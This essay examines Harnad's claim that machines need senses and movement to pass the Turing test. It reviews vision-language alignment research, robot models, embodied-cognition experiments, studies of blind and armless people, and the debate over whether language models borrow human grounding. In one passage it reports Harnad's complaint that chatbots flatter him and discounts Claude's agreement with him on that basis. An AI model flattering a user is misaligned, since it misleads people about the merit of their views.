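Engineers have found it easier to connect words to pictures after the fact than Harnad's argument suggests. A vision model trained only on images turns each image into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. A language model does the same with sentences. The two spaces start out unrelated, and engineers usually connect them by training on images with captions. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known example, learned from 400 million captioned images.

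In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models learning from different kinds of data develop increasingly similar representation spaces as they grow. If it is right, one might be able to line up a language model's space with a vision model's by shape alone, as one can lay an unlabelled map over a satellite photograph by matching the coastlines. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) showed that some such matching was feasible, but described large-scale matching as an open challenge.

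Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, have since done it with large collections, without giving their program any correct pairs. The program sorts the images into 30 clusters, does the same with the sentences, and searches for the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities among them. It repeats this on different samples and uses the results to estimate which sentence goes with which image. Then it rotates one space to bring the estimated partners closer together, estimates the matches again from the new positions, and repeats these two steps a hundred times.

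Schnaus and colleagues tested the match on new images by measuring what share of captions it ranked above the right one. Random matching would score 0.5 and perfect matching 0. The average over 21 combinations of vision and language models was 0.154, or about 15 captions in every hundred. CLIP scored 0.0006. When the training images and sentences came from different collections, the average was 0.236. The match got scenes and broad kinds of object right but often missed the details.

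A month later, *From Pairwise to Collective*, by Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), reduced the error from 0.146 to 0.010 by combining several models on each side before looking for a match. The resulting map sorted images from ten collections into named categories correctly 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 10.9 per cent. A similar map fitted to 41,391 correct pairs was right only 24.7 per cent of the time. But the method did no better than chance at matching X-rays and other medical scans, or molecules, to their descriptions, although using correct pairs produced fairly good matches in both cases. Specialised fields like these may still require a modest number of matched examples. *SOTAlign*, by Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), combines a limited number of pairs, 10,000 by default, with many more unmatched images and sentences.

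Researchers dispute how much vision models and language models have in common. They usually measure this by finding the ten nearest neighbours of an image and of its caption, then counting how many the two share. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap was 13.5 per cent with 1,024 items to choose from, but only 0.8 per cent with 15 million. With so many items available, a vision model may match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

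Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report somewhat more positive results in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* Using about a thousand items with clear captions, they found overlaps above 30 per cent between separate vision and language models, higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text halves. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models overlapped by about 50 per cent. These results are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues, because a thousand items are too few to test the details.

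These results count against the strictest form of Harnad's view about the order of learning. The language models learned from text first, and a program later connected their sentences to images with few or no examples. Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary would be much better off with a large box of unlabelled photographs added. But the learner would still need the photographs and the ability to tell what was in them. The vision models had already learned to tell kinds of things apart in images, which Harnad says must come first. They had not learned to do anything with those things, however, so he would not count this as direct grounding.

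None of these experiments involved a conversation, and lining up a language model's space with a vision model's does not change anything the language model writes. But the experiments suggest that text captures the rough structure of the visible world, which would help explain how text-only models answer ordinary questions about it. A judge would do better to ask about details, where language models and vision models differ. The experiments also provide little evidence about force and movement.

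### Robots that start with a language model

Robot builders often begin with words and pictures and add action last. In 2023, Google DeepMind took models that had learned from text and captioned images on the web and trained them further on recordings of a robot arm at work. The resulting model, RT-2, produces movements as strings of numbers, the same way it produces words. When someone asked it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, although the robot recordings had not taught it what "extinct" meant. A version trained only on the robot recordings did far worse.

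Newer robots can do more. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that controls wheeled robots with arms. The robots have tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never entered. When the company left web data out of the training, the robots got worse at picking out unfamiliar objects by name. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, reasons in words before it moves. In one demonstration, it looked up the local recycling rules and sorted a pile of rubbish by them.

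Contrary to Harnad's prediction, the earlier training was useful to these robots well before they had learned a thousand categories by handling things. He could object that this training included pictures as well as words, so language alone doesn't explain the benefit. He also distinguishes between building useful tools and explaining how people do what they do, and a robot that sorts rubbish may do nothing to explain how a child learns. That is a fair point about people, but it doesn't support the necessity claim, which covers any machine that could pass T2. However, none of these robots is close to passing T3, so they don't show that a machine that starts with words can get that far. They may also fall short of Harnad's standard for meaning, because a robot that picks up the toy dinosaur when asked has connected the word to something other than words but can do very little else with the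 toy.

The evidence that learning to act makes a model better at conversation is weaker. Google tested this indirectly in 2023 with PaLM-E, which it made by training its PaLM language models on images and robot tasks. The smallest version lost 87 per cent of its performance on tests of writing text, and the largest lost about 4 per cent. In 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that training a model to move could still damage what the model had learned from the web. The company prevented this by keeping the movement training from changing the language part of the model.

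Those tests covered language in general, but any benefit from having a body would more likely show up in answers about force, balance and grip. An experimenter could put questions like the ones about the suitcase and the stuck drawer to a model, a copy of it given robot training, and a copy given an equal amount of extra training on text. If only the robot-trained copy improved, and only on those questions, that would be evidence that acting in the world adds something to conversation that text leaves out.

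## Whether human language depends on the senses and on movement

People who grow up without sight or without arms learn to talk in the same families and schools as everyone else. Comparing them with other people is a little like comparing a model with its robot-trained copy. The comparison also tests one of Harnad's premises, that people talk about the world by drawing on the abilities they use to perceive and handle it. If that is true of each ability separately, a person who lacks one should talk less well about the things they would have learned about through it.

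### Two theories of meaning

Embodied theories of meaning give Harnad's premise its strongest support. In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that a person who thinks about dogs partly re-enacts, or simulates, what happened in their brain when they saw, heard and stroked dogs. On his view, the concept of a dog is the ability to run such simulations, with no separate abstract symbol behind them. Arthur Glenberg, who asked people about using newspapers as scarves, holds a similar view about sentences.

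In 2008, Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza put forward the main rival theory, that concepts are abstract but linked to perception and movement. In their view, when you hear "kick", you retrieve the concept, and activity then spreads to the part of the brain that moves your leg. They compared this with Pavlov's dogs, which salivated when they heard a bell but didn't need to salivate to recognise it. They allowed that sensory and motor information enriches a concept when someone uses it. A person who had never held a hammer would still have the concept of one, but would lack some of the sensory and motor information that usually comes with it.

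Both theories predict that the motor system becomes active when people read about actions, and brain scans have often shown this. In 2004, Olaf Hauk and colleagues reported that reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas at or near those that move the tongue, fingers and feet. But such scans can't show whether the activity helps people understand the words. According to *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, simulation might be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or neither. To find out which is true, researchers have to interfere with simulation or find people who can't do it.

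### A pen moving towards you

In 2002 Glenberg and Michael Kaschak looked for signs of simulation in how quickly people move. Their participants held down a button to see a sentence and then judged whether it made sense. To say yes, they let go and pressed a second button, which was either nearer to their body or farther away. "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement towards you, and "You handed Art the pen" describes a movement away. If understanding the first sentence involves simulating a movement towards your body, you should be quicker to press the nearer button. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, against an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds.

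This action-sentence compatibility effect became some of the best-known evidence for embodied meaning, but other researchers had trouble reproducing it. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt by 18 laboratories, which published their analysis plan in advance. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part, as did Benjamin Bergen, who later ran Turing tests with Cameron Jones. The analysis covered 1,278 participants, who heard the sentences through headphones.

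The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, before native English speakers let go of the first button.

| Sentence | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the body | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Away from the body | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The times for the two matching conditions add up to 3,870 milliseconds, the same total as for the two mismatching conditions. No laboratory found a reliable effect in either native English speakers or fluent speakers of English as a second language.

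Morey and colleagues warn against treating this result as disproving embodied theories, because they tested only one version of one experiment and researchers have reported motor effects with other methods, including brain scans. Their caution is reasonable, but much of this other evidence shows only that motor activity accompanies understanding, which Mahon and Caramazza also expect.

### Language areas in the brain

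Evelina Fedorenko's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finds each volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. These areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond to both speech and writing. They respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic, listen to music, or watch and imitate other people's movements. If understanding a sentence consisted of sensory and motor activity, one might expect language and action to share much of the brain.

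Studies of brain damage support the same conclusion. A large stroke can destroy nearly all of a person's language but leave them able to do sums or play chess. People with motor neurone disease can lose almost all movement and still write books.

This separation counts against the strongest embodied theories, but it is weaker evidence that conversation can do without the senses and movement. The language areas might interpret a sentence and then rely on other areas, possibly including those for sight and movement, for knowledge of dogs or staircases. Most of this evidence also comes from adults, and a language area that can work without movement in an adult may still have needed crawling and grasping in childhood to develop. Studies of people who have lacked a sense or a limb since birth can better test that possibility.

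### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might take yellow to be a texture. But in 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a four-year-old called Kelli, blind from birth, who understood that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes.

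Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. The participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted cards with animals' names on them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers compared how often each group put two animals in the same pile. The blind and sighted groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

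Fifteen of the 20 blind participants said that elephants are bigger than rhinos, as did 19 of the 20 sighted ones. Half the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, however. Just over half said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin. (Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.)

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. If blind people instead remembered what sighted people tell them, they should have done best on colour, which the sighted participants found easiest to put into words, but they did worst on it. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65 per cent of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird.

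Colour is harder to infer in this way, since polar bears, swans and sheep have little in common except being white. In *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that what sighted people say gives blind people little help with animal colours. This may be because people seldom mention a colour that everyone can see, such as the white of a sheep.

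Marina Bedny's group has since found that blind people reason about colour much as sighted people do, even when they don't know an object's colour. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, describes a study of 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. Only about half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, because a stop sign's colour matters to its function, and they made the same kind of judgement about objects the researchers had invented.

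In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects are likely to have. Both groups expected a fairy-tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are usually for children, and that colours catch a child's attention. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's. The estimates of a text-only version of GPT-4, now an old model, correlated at about 0.5 with those of each group.

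Blind people even share some of the associations that French thought a person could get only through experience. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found a weaker form of the same tendency in people blind from an early age.

The remaining differences would usually be enough to tell a blind person from a sighted one. In the task with the parrot and the giraffe, sighted participants gave the most common sighted answer 74 per cent of the time on average, and blind participants gave it 55 per cent of the time. Given how much individuals varied, a judge who asked one blind and one sighted person all the questions, and guessed that whoever gave more of those answers was sighted, would be right about nine times in ten.

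Such a judge would need to prepare questions in advance, because little of this shows in ordinary conversation. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of experiments on embodied theories, notes that blind people talk just like sighted people and show no sign of lacking concepts. It cites evidence that they may be better than sighted people at understanding grammatically difficult sentences.

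More subtly, blind people may know an object's colour without using it. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in one earlier study could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Language models behave somewhat similarly in tests by Chlapanis and colleagues, where they are better at rating a word's associations than at producing the right ones unprompted. Blind people can plainly hold a conversation despite this, so the same habit need not make a machine fail the Turing test.

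### Recognising actions without arms

Some embodied theories hold that you recognise what another person is doing by covertly imitating it, which you can't do with a limb you have never had. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this idea in eight experiments on people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation, the participants could recognise, predict and remember arm movements as well as other people could.

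*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people without typical arms, including the original five, with 27 typical adults. Participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The clips began at a third of a second and got longer step by step. The eight needed a median of 4.3 steps to name the action, and the typical adults needed 4.7.

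The results changed when the picture was poor. In another experiment, participants saw only twelve moving dots marking an actor's main joints. The table gives the median number of actions they recognised out of 20.

| Participants | Arm actions | Leg actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
| 27 typical adults | 14 | 17 |

The eighth participant, who was born without arms or legs, did worse than the typical adults on both kinds of action. When they watched ordinary videos of the same arm actions, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

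Vannuscorps and Caramazza had previously concluded that people could recognise actions without motor simulation, even from such poor displays. They now think that motor simulation helps when an action is hard to make out. This fits the second of the three possibilities, that simulation is useful but not necessary.

The group had only eight people, and not all of them lacked experience of grasping, since one had working hands attached close to her shoulders and others had a few fingers. The experiments also tested only visual recognition, which is just part of what people need to talk about actions. A closer test would be to ask people born without arms the questions about the slipping glass and the stuck drawer. If they answered as well as anyone else, that would show that people can learn this by watching and listening.

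### Passing as a colour perceiver

The sociologist Harry Collins has tested whether people can talk convincingly about things they cannot do. He spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he realised that he could essentially pass as one of them. He calls this interactional expertise, fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out.

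In 2006 Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions about the physicist's field. Nine researchers in that field compared the two sets of answers. Seven could not tell which set was the physicist's, and two chose Collins's.

Collins had a typical body and lacked only one profession's skills, so his experiments with colour-blind people are more relevant to a machine without senses. They use a version of Turing's party game in which a judge with normal colour vision questions two hidden people, one who also has normal colour vision and one who is colour-blind and pretends not to be. In an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), Collins said that judges could not tell the two apart. He said this was because colour-blind people have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour.

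As a check, experimenters can also run the game in reverse, with people who have normal vision trying to pass as colour-blind. They should find this harder, because they have rarely spent much time among colour-blind people. The results in *Experiments with interactional expertise* fit this prediction. People who had long been part of a group's conversation were indistinguishable from its full members, while those who had not could be told apart. Collins and his colleagues later ran the game with blind people, who passed as sighted far more easily than sighted people passed as blind.

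If the judges had just been bad at the game, they should have done badly in both directions. But the games were short, and the judges made up their own questions. A judge who asked the players to sort a list of animals by shape and colour might well have caught the blind ones. The games therefore show only that a stranger making up questions in a short game may not notice a missing sense.

In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins argues that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have. If nobody could see, for example, there would be no word for yellow. But one person can learn the language without having that kind of body, as long as the others in the community do. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016), he argues that language is at least as important as bodily practice for human understanding, and often more important.

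### How little body is enough

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence, argued in 1967 that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. His dispute with Collins was partly about Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She was sixty, had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. Her family had always done everything for her, and she had never used her hands. Other people read to her. Sacks found that she spoke fluently and was intelligent and exceptionally well read.

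Douglas Lenat, of the CYC project, pointed to Madeleine as evidence that a mind needs very little body. Dreyfus replied that she had far more of a body than a computer does. Her body had an inside and an outside, people could move it around in the world, and she had physical and emotional feelings. Collins thought the main difference was that Madeleine belonged to a community of speakers and computers did not. He suggested that a person needs only as much body as it takes to learn a language, such as working ears and a way to speak.

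Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that Collins misunderstands embodiment, partly because he treats the body as a collection of parts and asks how many one could remove. Madeleine could not use her hands, but she could feel with them, and she had a lifetime of being lifted, fed and turned over. With Sacks's encouragement, she eventually learned to use her hands and became a sculptor.

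The dispute had narrowed by the time of *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), much of which is about whether, and how far, a person's ability to join in a community's talk diminishes as the body becomes more minimal. Researchers can investigate that question, whereas a general argument over whether the body matters might never be settled. Dreyfus thought that Selinger and Collins both had a point, but that Collins still underrated how much full understanding depends on bodily involvement.

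"Full understanding" is a higher standard than good conversation. Dreyfus had earlier argued that someone who has mastered the way surgeons talk still doesn't understand surgery unless they can tell one cut from another and judge which is right. He may be right, but his argument allows that a person could master the talk without the skill. Much of what he says against Collins could therefore be true even if a machine passed the verbal test. To support the claim that a machine needs senses and movement to pass, he would have to show that surgeons could tell from conversation alone that the other person had never operated.

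Madeleine was already fluent and knowledgeable when Sacks met her, which is good evidence that people can become both without seeing or using their hands. Other evidence suggests that walking is not essential either. In 2002 Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll reported that young children who could not walk because of spinal muscular atrophy learned language early, if anything.

### Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking

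Turing cited Helen Keller's education to argue that a machine without eyes or legs could still be educated. Harnad accepts that people with disabilities can talk as well as anyone, but says they all have some sensorimotor capacity. He writes that neither Keller nor the physicist Stephen Hawking is "a disembodied email-only module".

Keller's education supports him in one respect. She could see and hear until she was nineteen months old. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, later spelled words into her palm, and Keller recalled understanding what this was for when Sullivan spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other, which is direct grounding through touch. But Keller also wrote freely about colours and sounds. The psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who was blind himself, complained in the 1930s that she was using words for things she had never experienced, though readers could still follow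 what she wrote.

Hawking could move normally until his early twenties, when he developed motor neurone disease. After an operation in 1985 he could no longer speak, and for more than thirty years he conversed through a computer. Towards the end, he controlled it by twitching a muscle in his cheek. He could still see and hear, and he could remember moving normally.

So Harnad is right about both of them, but his reply weakens the claim that a machine needs all the capacities T3 tests. Hawking kept up written conversation for decades without being able to pick up a cup. If "some sensorimotor capacity" is enough, a machine needs much less than T3 requires.

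Harnad might answer that Hawking still had a latent capacity to move, and lacked only working nerves and muscles. This can't be said of people born without a limb or without sight. Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite evidence that the motor cortex contains no representation of a limb that was never there, because neighbouring parts of the body take over the space. People born blind don't have a latent capacity for normal sight either. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five young people in India soon after surgery gave them useful sight for the first time. They did little better than chance at picking out by sight an object they had felt. They improved within days, but they had been able to talk for years before the surgery.

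Harnad calls disability an anomalous case and a poor basis for explaining what people can generally do. That is sensible advice for designing a robot, but a claim about what is necessary must also hold in unusual cases. Some disabled people use language while lacking several of the capacities T3 tests, even in latent form.

These cases also affect what a judge may expect from a machine. The machine could tell its pen pals that it was blind and could move very little, or that it had no sense of smell, but it couldn't say that it had no body. It would still have to write convincingly about being hungry, having an itch it couldn't scratch or waking up with a stiff neck.

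### From very little to none

No known speaker has lacked every sense and all movement. Madeleine could hear and feel, Keller could feel and move, and Hawking could see and hear. Each of them managed without some of these abilities, but it doesn't follow that a person could manage without all of them. Similarly, a person can lose either kidney and live, but someone who loses both needs a machine to do the work.

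The senses may compensate for one another in a similar way. Blind people can learn the shape of a cup by touch, and people without arms can learn about grasping by watching it. Kim and colleagues point to evidence that blind people become better than sighted people at recognising voices and Braille-like patterns. Every human case so far fits the view that some contact with the world is necessary but almost any kind will do. This is the version of Harnad's premise that best fits the evidence. It requires far less than T3, though, and a computer with a microphone and a few touch sensors might satisfy it.

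The human cases can't show whether even this much is necessary, because people receive language through their senses, by hearing speech, seeing print or signs, or feeling letters in their palm. A child who could do none of these would never learn to talk, but the reason might be that she received no language rather than that she lacked other experience of the world. Engineers can separate the two by training a text-only model.

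## Whether a system trained on human text draws on human experience

A text-only model has never seen or touched anything, but the people who wrote its training text have. Harnad uses this to explain why language models converse so much better than he predicted. He thinks the models exploit the writers' grounding, so their success does not show that words work without grounding.

### The Big Gulp

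Harnad calls all the books, articles, web pages and chats that a language model is trained on the "Big Gulp". In *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me* (Harnad, 2023), he wrote that ChatGPT talks about nothing, and that any connection between its words and the world is in the heads of the original authors and the reader.

By 2025 he was writing that language models "pass T2 by cheating", with the Big Gulp as their crib notes. The remark appears in his replies to students under *2a. Turing, A.M. (1950) Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2025), a page on his course website. He also admits there that he was wrong to say for years that ungrounded computation alone could never pass T2, but adds that the models proved him wrong "only by cheating".

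In another reply on the same page, Harnad says that a system that cheats does not pass. This is hard to reconcile with his concession that language models have passed T2, which would make his prediction false however they did it. If cheating disqualifies them, they haven't proved him wrong. He could also have said that no model has passed yet, since the best-known result, Jones and Bergen's 73 per cent for GPT-4.5, comes from five-minute chats, and he tells the same students that T2 should last a lifetime.

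Harnad still makes this charge in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (Harnad, 2026), a dialogue posted in June 2026. He tells Anthropic's Claude that language models cheat by using crib notes from countless speakers whose own words are grounded. Claude agrees, but this is weak support because Harnad often complains that chatbots flatter him.

A chatbot also wrote the fullest version of the comparison with crib notes. Under *2b. Harnad, S. (2008) The Annotation Game* (2025), another page on the course website, a student asked whether GPT's statistics count as computation. Harnad began his reply by saying that the algorithm is computation but the text it works on is not part of the algorithm. He then had Claude finish the reply and told the student he had done so. Claude's part compares the model to a student who looks up the answers in notes during an exam.

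A model doesn't have its training text with it when it answers, though it may be able to search the web. It keeps only the numbers that training adjusted. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its 15 trillion tokens of training text, at roughly four characters each, would take up about 60,000 gigabytes. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but this one can't have kept more than a small part of that text. It is more like a student who studied other people's notes for years than one who takes those notes into the exam.

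Harnad tells his students that language models don't just parrot the text they were trained on, which he calls the Big Gulp, but recombine its words, as people do with the language and experience they have taken in. He then asks the students why this is not cheating and leaves them to answer.

### Patterns that appear only in enormous amounts of text

Even if the training text is a set of crib notes, that doesn't explain how a model gets such good answers out of it. In *Doing and Feeling*, Harnad calls the models' skill with words "so far unexplained". His main attempt to explain it is *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4 that appeared in a journal in February 2025. In it, he suggests nine features of language and learning that might help a model, and he calls these suggestions hunches. The general idea is that people's language is subject to constraints too large in scale for anyone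 to notice, and that a model trained on enough text picks them up.

Harnad wonders whether billions of sentences, taken together, resemble the world they describe, even though single words and sentences do not. A drawing of a cat looks like a cat, but neither the word "cat" nor the sentence "The cat is on the mat" does. Nobody could hold enough sentences in mind to see the resemblance, but a network might be able to use it. Harnad offers no test of this idea, but the experiments that matched sentences to photographs by comparing how each set was arranged suggest that he is right about broad categories, if not about details.

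Two of the hunches concern rules. A model can learn ordinary grammar and style from examples of what people do and don't say, much as children learn grammar mostly by listening and imitating. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that there are deeper rules of grammar that nobody ever breaks, and has suggested that they may be limits on what people can think. If so, everything people write stays within those limits, and a model that imitates their writing will stay within them too.

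Another hunch comes from research on how people learn categories. Two greens look more alike than a green and a blue that are just as far apart in wavelength. Learning a difficult distinction, such as telling cancerous cells from healthy ones, has a similar but much weaker effect. In artificial neural networks too, learning makes the internal representations of things in the same category more alike, and those of things in different categories less alike. Harnad suggests that the same may happen when a model learns categories from descriptions, and that this may partly make up for its lack of senses. A related hunch is that learning a category, whether by sense or by description, means finding the few features that matter and ignoring the rest.

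He also mentions the close link between producing and understanding speech, the small grounding sets he found in dictionaries, and the way descriptions extend what people have learned through their senses. His list also includes the dependence of T2 on T3, which helps explain why GPT-4 does well only if it means that the people who wrote the text could sense and act in the world, and that their writing reflects this. If it means that a system can't talk like a person without a robot's abilities, it predicts that GPT-4 will do badly.

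Harnad claims only that some of these features may explain some of the models' success, and he thinks none of them gets a model beyond words defined by other words. Their effect is hard to assess because he gives no measurements and doesn't predict what a model would get wrong. But each is a reason to think that text contains more than it seems to, and the more of a model's success they explain, the less the model needs a body to write a good letter.

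Harnad writes that GPT, because it lacks grounding, could not recognise or handle the things it talks about, even though it can describe and discuss them. That would make it fail T3, but not T2. When a student suggested that a machine would choose a ruler rather than a teapot for drawing a circle, Harnad replied that making causal inferences in words is part of passing T2, and that language models can do it.

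### Whether the source of an ability can disqualify it

In a reply on *2a. Turing, A.M. (1950) Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Harnad sums up Turing's method as "What it's impossible to distinguish, don't distinguish!" This seems to rule out the charge of cheating. A student pointed out on the same page that T2 tests whether anyone can tell the machine's replies from a person's, not how the machine arrived at them.

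The source of a machine's answers sometimes matters. If a machine secretly forwarded every message to a man in the next room, the man would be passing the test. In Block's thought experiment, programmers write every reply in a table in advance, so they would deserve the credit for the machine's answers. A language model that only repeated other people's answers would be cheating in the same way. It may do this with famous questions, but a judge can easily make up new ones.

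Harnad's better objection to the Big Gulp rests on the purpose of the Turing test, which he thinks is to check whether scientists have found a mechanism that could explain how people do what they do. A machine that learns to converse from trillions of words of human writing doesn't explain how people came to have anything to say. It also doesn't learn as people do. By their early teens, children have heard or read perhaps 100 million words, and Llama trained on roughly 100,000 times as many. A language model could therefore be a poor theory of human conversation even if it wrote perfect letters. But the claim that a machine needs senses and movement to pass T2 covers any machine that could pass, whether or not it works as people do.

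Harnad also used to allow candidates to have something like the Big Gulp. In 2008 he doubted that a computer could answer detailed questions about what things feel like, however rich its database. The programs he had criticised in the 1980s and 1990s also depended on people with eyes and hands, who typed in what they knew. He said that such a program probably wouldn't pass, but he didn't say that it would be cheating if it did.

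People also get most of their words from others. In the post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad answers an anonymous correspondent who thinks that language models are grounded through the experiences of the people they learned from. The correspondent compares them to blind people, who learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad replies that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". He argues that blind people can understand what they are told only because they have direct experience through their other senses.

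This difference between a blind person and a text-only model is real, and it may well affect what words mean to each of them. But a blind player who passes as sighted in one of Collins's games still learned what to say about colour from sighted people. The game requires the player to pretend, but nobody says that learning about colour from other people makes the performance invalid.

Harnad's account of teaching further weakens his charge. Someone who teaches you what a zebra is by describing one usually knows what the words refer to, but Harnad says they don't need to: "The right words are enough." A textbook can teach you this way, and so can GPT. T2 also requires a candidate only to produce the right words.

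A pen pal also has to learn from the letters. If a friend writes about a new kind of tool, the pen pal should be able to use its name sensibly in the next letter. Harnad says a definition can't ground a new word for a language model, because none of the words in the definition are grounded for it either. But the model can still use the word. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast. When they asked for an example, it wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started "doing these crazy farduddles".

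### Having the capacity or borrowing it

If every success by a system trained on human text counts as cheating, no such system can refute the necessity claim. It is hard to see how any other system without senses could refute it either, because a machine must get its English from somewhere, and all English comes ultimately from people with bodies. Harnad says that an algorithm that passed without the Big Gulp would not be cheating, but an algorithm given no human language wouldn't know the word "cat", let alone be able to write for forty years to someone who keeps cats. The necessity claim would then be safe from refutation only because of how Harnad scores the test, and it would no longer be the empirical hypothesis he originally proposed.

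It helps to separate two claims:

- **Own capacity:** a system can pass T2 only if it has the capacities that T3 tests.
- **Borrowed capacity:** a system can pass T2 only if it has those capacities or has learned, directly or through others, from people who have them.

The necessity claim is that a machine needs its own capacity to sense and move in order to pass T2. A text-only model that passed T2 under the lifelong criterion without that capacity would refute this claim, no matter who wrote its training text. It would not refute the claim that a machine must borrow from people's capacity to sense and move. This second claim is almost certainly true of any machine that engineers will build, because people invented the languages it would use. The only counterexamples are far-fetched, such as Block's table coming into existence by accident. But the second claim doesn't require engineers to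 give the machine a body, because people have already seen and handled things and written about them.

A text-only model can draw on human experience much as a clerk who has never left the office can use a street map to give directions over the telephone. Surveyors had to visit the streets to make the map, but the clerk can use it to describe a route that no surveyor ever took. The clerk will make mistakes if the map leaves out a steep hill or if a road has since closed. Likewise, a text-only model may know too little about grip and balance because people seldom write about them, and it will need new text as the world changes.

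Researchers could test how much a model relies on reports of a particular experience by removing every passage about swimming from its training text, then comparing its answers about swimming with those of a model trained on the full text. If the first model did much worse, that would show how much the second relied on people's writing about swimming. If it did nearly as well, it must have inferred much of its answers from passages about related things, such as water, breathing and tired arms. Neither result would show that a machine has to swim to answer questions about swimming.

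Harnad makes a different claim in a recent article, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, which he wrote under his own name rather than as a dialogue. He calls language models "T2 systems" and says that grounding requires T3 capacity, especially the ability to act. In 1994 he had said that a pure symbol system could never pass T2. The newer claim is only about what connects words to things, so a language model could pass T2 for a lifetime without contradicting it.

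### Whether a model's words inherit their reference

Others think a language model may get more than useful patterns from its training text. If the writers' words referred to things in the world, perhaps the model's words do too.

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that people can refer to someone about whom they know almost nothing true. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had discovered first. They are still talking about Peano, because they got his name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. By contrast, Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has no connection with Churchill, so it hasn't drawn a picture of him.

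In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model differs from an ant whose trail happens to spell a word, because the model learned from words that people had used to refer to things. This history may be enough for the model's own words to refer. If they are right, a text-only model can talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without ever having had sense organs. But their argument concerns only what the model's words mean, and the model will write the same text whether its word "Peano" refers to the man or to nothing.

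Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask a similar question about vectors, the lists of numbers a neural network computes with. In a later post about the paper, they ask whether the vectors of a model trained only on text are ever about dogs or rainstorms, or whether people merely interpret them that way. In the paper, they distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including a connection to the senses and movement. They argue that reference is the one that matters here, and that some language models have it.

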